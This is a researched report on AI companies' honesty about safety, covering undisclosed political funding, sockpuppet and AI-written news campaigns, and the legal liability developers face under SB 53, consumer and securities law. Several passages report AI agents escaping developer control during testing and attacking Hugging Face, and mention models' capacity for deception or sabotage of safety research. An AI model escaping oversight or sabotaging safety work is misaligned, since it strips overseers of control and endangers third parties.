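Companies can also mislead people without saying anything false. If a developer published only the tests its model passed, every sentence in its system card could still be true. To prove the card misleading, even an investigator with the full test log would have to show that the omitted results would have changed a reader's view of the model.

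Anthropic announced the revision of its scaling policy and argued for it, so the revision is not in itself safety-washing. The charge could apply if Anthropic kept using the old promise to reassure customers or lawmakers after withdrawing it. The original promise could also have been misleading if the company's leaders privately expected to drop it as soon as it became a burden. Only their records from that time could settle this, and none are public.

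Vague language, low scores and faults that appear after release are weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest companies produce them too. A pattern across many statements would be stronger evidence. An investigator with access to internal records could take a random sample of a company's past safety claims, compare each with the records from the same week, and count how many errors made the company look safer than it was and how many made it look less safe. Honest mistakes should include some of both, so if nearly every error made the company look safer, carelessness would be a poor explanation.

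## How much of the AI industry's paid persuasion is disclosed?

The public can trace most of the money that AI companies and their leaders give to super PACs, but much less of what they spend on nonprofits, coalitions and social media posts. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-linked super PACs and nonprofits that don't disclose their donors before the 2026 midterm elections. Disclosure records mostly help people who look for them. Someone who gets an email from a parents' coalition, or reads a post by a favourite commentator, often can't tell that an AI company or its investors paid for it, and so has no reason to treat it as cautiously as the company's own statement.

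### What US law requires

Disclosure requirements depend more on the channel the money goes through than on the message it pays for. Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes their filings, while nonprofits report mainly to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

| Channel | Required disclosure | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | Total spending, issues, and which parts of government they contacted | Congress, which publishes it, every quarter |
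| Coalition | Usually none; in California, a ballot-measure committee must name its sponsor and donors | State election officials, soon after it forms and then regularly |
| Super PAC | Donors and payees above $200 | FEC, monthly or quarterly in an election year; large ad purchases within 24 or 48 hours |
| Non-disclosing nonprofit | Total income and spending; donors only if they gave specifically for election ads | IRS, up to about 11 months after the financial year ends; FEC for election ads |
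| Influencer | A label on paid posts about commercial products, but generally not on posts about policy or candidates | The audience, in the post |
| News-like site | A label on paid articles that advertise products, but generally not the site's owners or funders | Readers, with the article |

Lobbying reports are the easiest to compare. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter and OpenAI spent $1 million. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, on issues including export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). But lobbying reports cover direct contact with officials, not advertising or gifts to groups that campaign for the same policies.

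Super PACs can also legally delay naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes a super PAC, unconnected with AI, that timed its activity so that voters would learn who funded it only after the primaries.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed competing California ballot measures on children's use of AI. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that both would support a merged version, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI backed it openly. The act would require companies to check users' ages and would ban advertising aimed at children. It would also require independent annual safety audits, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

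OpenAI's role in the coalition behind the measure was also on record. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California form that Ann O'Leary signed for the company on 22 January, identifies a committee whose name includes "sponsored by OpenAI". According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the measure, but Gizmodo could not establish how much of that went to the coalition.

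The Standard found that many of the coalition's emails asking child-safety groups for support did not make OpenAI's funding clear, and that the coalition's website did not mention the company. Mysterium VPN, a software seller whose blog summarises the investigation, says that emails in February described the project as "sponsored by Common Sense". A flyer named OpenAI in the fine print, but that mention was gone by March. If this account is right, the coalition disclosed less to potential supporters as its campaign went on.

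At least two organisations withdrew after learning who the funder was. One anonymous nonprofit leader told the Standard that the emails were "pretty misleading", though perhaps not outright lies. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, had found out earlier and declined to join. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed* quotes him as saying he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children. In a reply reported by a French summary, *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, the coalition and an OpenAI executive defended the policy without explaining the emails, saying they were fighting for the country's strictest law on AI and child safety.

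The California form named the sponsor to state officials. To learn this from the form, the head of a small charity would have had to suspect that the coalition had a corporate sponsor and search a state database before answering an email. The January announcement was easier to find, but it concerned a ballot measure. According to the Wikipedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, the partners had put the measure on hold before the coalition sought endorsements in March for a list of policy priorities.

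The funder's identity was relevant to the decision. EPIC (2026) and other groups objected that the ballot measure would limit families' ability to sue, and at least seven families were suing OpenAI at the time. An organisation could support age checks and still want to know that a defendant in those cases was paying for the campaign. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) used its own name when it wrote to California's governor in August to support a bill on companion chatbots.

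### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future (LTF), which started in August 2025, runs the largest network of AI super PACs. It backs candidates from both parties who favour a single national approach to regulating AI, which its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, calls "a smart national regulatory framework for AI" in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its ads often discuss the economy or immigration rather than AI, a strategy it took from the cryptocurrency industry. A Texas voter could therefore see that a group called American Mission had paid for an ad praising a "MAGA warrior" without learning that the money came from AI investors.

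Most of those investors are publicly identified. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used FEC filings to trace $125 million to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. In April, LTF said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Some of the difference may be pledges that had not yet been paid, and some may be gifts to Build American AI, LTF's sister nonprofit, which does not disclose its donors.

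The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million to LTF in 2025 and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Gizmodo (2026). LTF had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. According to Stan (2026), Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that the couple had no plans to give more because LTF had become a distraction for the company. He did not announce this publicly, and outsiders learned of it when The New York Times obtained his message at the end of September. FEC filings could show that the second gift had not arrived, but not that he had decided against it.

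Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter election-finance rules, also alleges that LTF's network hid where its money went. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), it announced an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big, LTF's super PACs for Republican and Democratic races. According to the filings, Think Big paid 96.8% of its spending to one new company, and American Mission paid 94.4% to another formed on the same day. Campaign Legal Center infers that both companies were shells that passed the money on to established advertising and campaign firms, which federal law would require the super PACs to name. The super PACs deny wrongdoing (Birnbaum, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026).

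The FEC can't currently decide who is right. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a fine. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that it had only two in October, with 307 enforcement cases waiting. It still lacked a quorum on 2 December, after 19 months without one, according to Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). Meanwhile, LTF's payments through new Delaware companies passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an Intercept investigation.

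### Does Leading the Future speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also said: "OpenAI does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations."

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published messages that are hard to reconcile with that statement. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote that four separate entities, including OpenAI, funded him. He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with the two leaders of Leading the Future (LTF), Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto. Hunt replied that neither LTF nor any affiliate had ever received funding from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the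 decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had been consulted when LTF was set up but was no longer involved.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, whose money could have reached Build American AI through LTF. The denials could then be literally true, though Leamer's remark about funders having a say would still need explaining. Build American AI's donor records would help settle this.

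Counts of a company's political spending also depend on whether they include its president's personal gifts. Citation Needed, which runs a public tracker, attributes 25% of $199 million in AI-related contributions to OpenAI. That share is about $50 million, the same amount that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave to Leading the Future (LTF) and MAGA Inc. combined. OpenAI would put its own total at zero.

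In June, OpenAI said it had made no donations to "political candidates or campaigns", less than five months after it signed a form naming it as sponsor of a political committee. The statement may be accurate if "campaigns" means only candidates' campaigns. OpenAI also wrote that advocacy groups should "be honest about whom they represent", which the coalition had often failed to do in its emails.

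### Invented reporters and anonymous accounts

Much of the evidence about covert campaigns comes from Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that criticises OpenAI. OpenAI has subpoenaed the group, so it has a stake in the dispute. But the group publishes much of its evidence, and outsiders can check some of it directly.

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which favours AI regulation, received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen at the news site The Wire by Acutus. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* found no public trace of Chen at the site. Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months without bylines or named editors, and a detection program classed 69% of them as wholly AI-generated and another 28% as partly so. The site's own code is stronger evidence than the program's results, since detectors can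 be wrong. The code contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask.

Model Republic inferred that LTF's network was behind the site, partly from links to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for LTF. LTF said it had not known about Acutus. The newsletter Obsolete quotes LTF as saying that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and reports that LTF said it had ended the vendor's engagement. LTF thus confirmed that a firm working for it used the site, but its reply does not establish who owned Acutus or whether LTF's money paid for the articles.

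The influencer campaign is better documented because the organisers tried to recruit a journalist. In May Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that she had been offered money to spread Build American AI's warnings about Chinese AI. Agencies were offering other influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* says influencers were encouraged to discuss risks to jobs, privacy and national security. The offers are good evidence that the campaign existed, but they don't show how many people accepted. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with LTF or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support.

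In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston then linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts. One mocked people who fear AI, and the other, "Jonathan Doomer", pretended to be one of them. Both began posting about AI on the same day in October 2025, around the time Build American AI started campaigning. The timing alone is weak evidence, but Transformer reports that Build American AI later admitted that an "outside vendor" ran anonymous accounts the two journalists had exposed. It is not public whether anyone at Build American AI approved the accounts.

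The Doomer account concealed its sponsor and posed as a critic of AI. One of its posts, quoted by Obsolete, answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Readers may have taken this for a real critic's view, so the account could discredit people who had nothing to do with it. An unlabelled advertisement also conceals its sponsor, but it expresses the sponsor's own position.

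### Posts that favoured Nvidia

On 16 November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to promote articles about AI. Some of the articles defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked critics of rapid AI development. Few of the posts showed any sign of sponsorship.

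The evidence comes from the links in the posts, which sent readers to articles through an intermediary address containing a code for the influencer and the campaign. Many of these links ended in a tag naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, as the source of the visit. In its 2023 contract terms, Urban Legend promised fees for tracked clicks and other actions, and one influencer had publicly advertised its paid programme. It is therefore reasonable to infer that Urban Legend ran the campaigns and paid for at least some of the posts. The company declined to comment. Cybernews reported in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* that the influencers' links began using a new intermediary address the day after the Midas Project contacted the company.

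It is less certain who Urban Legend's clients are. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, and others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to the White House adviser David Sacks. Cybernews says there is no conclusive link between Nvidia and the campaigns. Nvidia stood to gain from the sales, but anyone who wanted to defend President Trump's decision to allow them also had a motive. Some of the campaigns also attacked OpenAI as "woke", which makes it unlikely that one client with one set of interests paid for everything.

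Some of the articles disclosed more than the posts promoting them. Four of the five articles on one site, Trending Politics, carried a "Sponsored" label, which readers who saw only the posts would have missed.

### Money on the side of regulation

Groups that want stricter AI rules also use nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. Public First Action, LTF's main opponent, has received $40 million from Anthropic. It gave about $24 million of its funds to three super PACs, one bipartisan and one for each party. Koltai found that ads from both networks praised Trump to some voters and criticised him to others, and often didn't mention AI.

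Anthropic announced its gifts, so the public knows more about them than about most of Public First Action's income. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. If that condition covered the full $40 million, the money for the super PACs must have come from other donors. Even if everyone obeys such a restriction, the gift can help an election campaign, because a nonprofit that receives money for education can spend more of its other funds on politics. Dario Amodei's $1 million gift is easier to trace because it went to a Public First super PAC.

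The two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety bill and lost in June. LTF is the larger network, but New York voters who saw ads from both sides had the same difficulty with each in finding out why the AI industry cared about the race.

Smaller groups vary in how much they disclose about their funding. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from OpenAI employees, must report its donors and had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, according to Inc. (2026). The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative child-safety coalition, planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. Gorge News Center's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026) names organisations on the coalition's policy council but not its donors. The Pro-Human AI Coalition's website lists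 its co-founders, including Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, but that list does not show who paid how much.

### OpenAI's demand that critics name their funders

OpenAI has argued in court that its critics should reveal who funds them. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas to Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and other groups that opposed its move towards a for-profit structure. O'Leary, who later signed the California form, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the main aim of the subpoenas was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". She wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors.

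The groups deny any ties to Musk or Meta. OpenAI was suspicious partly because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly owners explained that they had taken the company's name from the street's former name. Calvin, who received one of the subpoenas, has publicly accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He objected to OpenAI's demand for his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had supported.

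O'Leary's general principle is sound, because a competitor's funding would be relevant to how the public judges a group's criticism. Encode had also filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so asking about links to him was not absurd. But the request for messages about a state bill went well beyond funding, and answering a subpoena costs a small nonprofit far more than it costs OpenAI to send one. Whatever OpenAI intended, such a subpoena could discourage criticism. It also gives the answers to OpenAI's lawyers, while a general disclosure rule would give them to the public and would have applied to OpenAI's own coalition a few months later.

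### What new rules would have revealed

One proposed remedy is to require messages to name their main funders, as California already does for ballot-measure advertisements. If that rule had also covered requests for endorsement, the child-safety groups would have known about OpenAI's funding before they signed. A similar rule for paid posts would have identified the sponsors of the TikTok videos and the chip campaign, if it applied to the client and the agency as well as the influencer, who may not know where the money came from. It would also have made the fake Doomer account unlawful, but someone would still have had to find out who ran it.

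Another proposal would make companies publish all their political and advocacy spending, including gifts to nonprofits and payments to consultants. These records would have shown how much OpenAI gave the coalition and when. They could also clear a company of suspicion. For example, a complete list from Nvidia would show whether it had paid Urban Legend. But the rule would not have revealed the Brockmans' gifts unless it covered senior executives, or Acutus if LTF's vendor really did act alone.

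A rule could require nonprofits to name their large donors. This would make it possible to check Leamer's statement about his four funders and identify the source of Public First Action's election money. The rule would face legal difficulties, because in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. The Court has been more willing to accept disclosure of election spending. Donors to unpopular causes can have good reasons to fear harassment, which is an argument for setting the threshold high enough to exempt small gifts.

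Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules and stricter separation between candidates and the outside groups that support them. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending, though that would do more to reduce spending than to reveal who pays for it. Campaign Legal Center believes existing law already requires disclosure in the case of the super PACs' alleged shell companies, so the FEC would mainly need enough commissioners to enforce it.

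AI companies don't have to wait for any of these rules. OpenAI has promised to be transparent if it ever starts donating to super PACs or candidates. It could extend that promise to every group it funds, starting by disclosing the dates and amounts of its payments to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition.

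## Can an AI company be punished for misleading the public?

US courts can punish an AI company for a false statement of fact about safety, but they rarely punish a vague promise. No court appears to have ruled yet that a frontier developer misled the public about safety. Three bodies of law apply, each with its own test:

| Law | Statements it covers | Main test | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
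| Frontier AI statutes | Claims about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework | Materially false or misleading, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | State attorney general |
| Consumer-protection law | Claims and omissions in promoting or selling a product | Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and, in many states, consumers |
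| Securities law | Claims connected with buying or selling a company's securities | False or misleading on a point that a reasonable investor would think important; often also intent or recklessness | SEC and investors |

Much of the political persuasion that AI companies pay for falls outside all three. When the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked charities for support without making OpenAI's funding clear, it was not selling a product or shares, and its emails did not concern catastrophic risk.

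### The bans in California and Illinois

California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

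To qualify for this exception, a company must have acted both in good faith and reasonably. Suppose a chief executive sincerely tells reporters that a model passed its biological-weapons tests, without asking the team that ran them. The executive acted in good faith, but a court might find it unreasonable not to ask. A company that checks its statements against its test records before making them public would have a much better defence, so the exception gives companies a reason to check.

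The ban covers a narrow subject. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must reach the law's threshold of deaths or damage and involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer that falsely called its chatbot safe for teenagers would not break this rule, even if the chatbot harmed thousands of them in separate incidents.

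Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but would not face this penalty. Amendments to the bill added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

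Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers the same subjects in nearly the same words and has the same exception. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same scale as in New York, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Again, only the attorney general can sue. National Law Review (2026) reports that the Illinois ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, so of the two bans only California's is in force.

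*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on LessWrong, raises the objection that such a ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. California limits this danger by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. But interviews and essays are voluntary, and a cautious lawyer might well advise executives to say less in them.

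Detecting a false statement is a bigger problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's paper, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 more favourably, as a law under which companies are trusted to disclose evidence and government bodies have the power to verify it. The objection seems stronger for now, because the state receives companies' summaries of internal risks but not the test data behind them.

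### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 came closest to being tested in February 2026, when the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Only the attorney general could have sued. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

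OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested the model could not do. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the relevant documents and found no ambiguity.

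If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its own policy, the good-faith exception would protect its statements about compliance. But California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and that provision has no good-faith exception. The attorney general might find it easier to penalise OpenAI for the release than for anything it said about the release, though a court would still have to decide what the ambiguous wording required. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public enforcement seems to have followed.

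### Florida's case against ChatGPT's marketing

Consumer-protection law has led to far more litigation, partly because it applies to every product. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* points out that no law exempts AI.

Florida sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, on 1 June 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office objects to OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", posts assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also objects to advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, because they did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. Florida further alleges that OpenAI claimed to test ChatGPT adequately while undermining safety for profit. Attorney General James Uthmeier told reporters that the company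 had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Action News Jax.

Under Florida law, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to their detriment. Florida does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, but to win civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, it must show that the company knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive. The lawsuit's ten counts also include fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. That is harder to prove, because the speaker generally must have known the statement was false and meant people to rely on it.

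The allegation about testing looks like one of Florida's stronger ones, since OpenAI's records could confirm or refute it. The case against the farm advertisement is weaker. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites a study that found errors in about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events. The study tested several chatbots, and only on questions about the news, so it is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT keeps harvest records.

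Florida's maximum penalty per violation is a hundredth of California's under SB 53, but the total in Florida could be much larger because ChatGPT has millions of users there and a court might count a great many violations.

### Eight more states

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own state court. They were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026), the states all allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks.

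Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states say OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as suitable for young people without adequately disclosing risks, such as reinforcing delusions or giving dangerous medical advice. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the states also allege OpenAI misled users about whether its safety testing was adequate while weakening safeguards to increase revenue.

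The statutes differ in detail, but broadly, each state has to show that OpenAI's statements or omissions were likely to mislead ordinary users. For this claim, a state would have to prove not only that ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice, but also that the danger was connected to something OpenAI said or should have disclosed.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving them, and that "no system is perfect". This answers the charge that OpenAI neglected children better than the charge that it misled their parents. Some of the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. If OpenAI's earlier statements were false, the new protections don't change that, though they may affect what a court orders now.

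The states suing OpenAI want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Arkansas goes further and also wants tests of advanced models halted until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

### California's case about safeguards

California's 16 November lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face is mainly about OpenAI's safeguards, not its statements. The Los Angeles Times reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

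Public statements are a secondary part of California's case against OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) says the state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI gave that assurance, it was specific enough for a court to check against the company's monitoring records.

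IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the state is making two claims, public nuisance and a breach of the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California could therefore win even if the court found that OpenAI had misled nobody. The state is not suing directly under SB 53.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits from unsafe practices, would matter far more.

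According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

### What a stock market listing changes

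Private companies cannot legally lie to people who buy their shares, but listing on a stock exchange creates many more possible plaintiffs and makes some claims easier to win. The SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements and misleading half-truths about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. Plaintiffs generally must show that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless. Private investors must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

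In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that investors in actively traded companies relied on a company's public misstatements, on the theory that a share price reflects public information. An investor who never read a system card could therefore sue over a false result in it if the result had inflated the share price. The rules for a prospectus are stricter. If Anthropic's prospectus contained an important false statement, people who bought the shares could sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

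Damages can be much larger than the penalties in SB 53. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in its share price costs stockholders $10 billion. Damages would be lower, because they go only to people who bought at the inflated price, but they could still be thousands of times SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

Securities law, however, protects investors, not the wider public. Someone harmed by a model would get nothing under these rules unless they had also lost money on the company's shares.

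The SEC has punished exaggerated claims about AI. Presto Automation, then listed on Nasdaq, sold restaurants a system that took drive-through orders by voice, and said it eliminated the need for people to take them. In January 2025 the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. It ordered Presto not to break the law again but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and weak finances. The SEC could prove its case because Presto had made a specific claim about how the product worked. Statements about safety are less often that specific.

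### Four sentences about one model

Suppose a large, listed developer publishes four sentences about its models, and its internal records later come out.

| Sentence | What the records show | Can someone sue successfully? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model refused 94% of requests for help with biological weapons." | It refused 71% | Probably, unless an exception applies |
| "We put safety first." | Managers cut testing short to match a rival's launch | Probably not on this sentence alone |
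| "Our next model will be safer." | The next model was less safe | Only if the company did not believe it or had no good reason to |
| "The model passed all nine tests described here." | It failed a tenth, which the company left out | Quite possibly, if the tenth test was important |

The refusal rate is the easiest claim to challenge because it does not match the test log. California would not have to find a customer harmed by the error. In a consumer case, OpenAI or any other developer could argue that people who use a chatbot for recipes and homework did not care how it answered questions about biological weapons.

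Courts call a sentence like "we put safety first" puffery, because they assume that sensible buyers discount general praise and because nobody can prove such a sentence true or false. The First Amendment also protects opinion, partly because people would speak much less freely if a jury could punish them for views it thought mistaken. But if a developer also says that its safety team can veto any launch, and the team has no such power, the developer has made a false statement of fact.

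A statement of opinion can still mislead. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe the model is safe" could mislead investors if nobody had tested the model. The Court also said a company need not disclose every fact that points the other way, so leaving out one junior engineer's doubts would probably not make the statement misleading.

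A forecast that turns out wrong is not necessarily a lie. Federal law protects listed companies from private suits over forecasts if they gave meaningful warnings of what might go wrong, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This protection does not cover statements in an initial public offering.

The sentence about nine tests is true, but readers might reasonably conclude from it that the model passed every important test. SB 53, Florida's statute and Rule 10b-5 all cover misleading statements as well as false ones. A failed test on making nerve agents would matter a great deal, while a failed test that duplicated another might not.

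In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't use Rule 10b-5(b) against a company for staying completely silent. SB 53 fills some of this gap by requiring large developers to summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. They can face a penalty if they don't.

### What lawsuits can bring out

These lawsuits usually begin after the public has relied on a statement, and often after someone has been harmed. But discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, can reveal more than the verdict, as it did in Musk's case against OpenAI. In the states' cases, outsiders could learn more about OpenAI from test logs and messages about launch dates than from a ruling on whether one advertisement was deceptive.

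Unlike stockholders, attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. In a stockholder's fraud suit, federal law generally pauses discovery until a judge decides that the case can proceed, so the stockholder may need a leak or a whistleblower to persuade the judge. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of states had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and that the company said it was cooperating. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve its records and not to punish employees for protected whistleblowing, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office.

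Investigators do not always get the records they demand. The Vanguard USA quotes California's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will keep sharing information.

Documents that a company hands over in a lawsuit may stay secret. Judges often restrict access to confidential material, and a settlement can end a case before a trial makes the evidence public. An attorney general who settles could require the company to publish the test records behind the disputed statements, which would help outsiders more than a fine would.

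## What are outside assessors allowed to see today?

Some outside assessors now see AI companies' internal records at the companies' invitation. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six assessors almost the same access as its own risk staff has. But companies still set most of the terms. Even when they cooperate fully, they can influence when an assessor arrives, which questions the assessor may answer, and what the public can read.

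### Who the assessors are and who pays them

A few small organisations do most of this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without human help and reviews companies' arguments about risk. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive people. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. In the survey by Brundage and colleagues, participation was voluntary and only a few developers took part.

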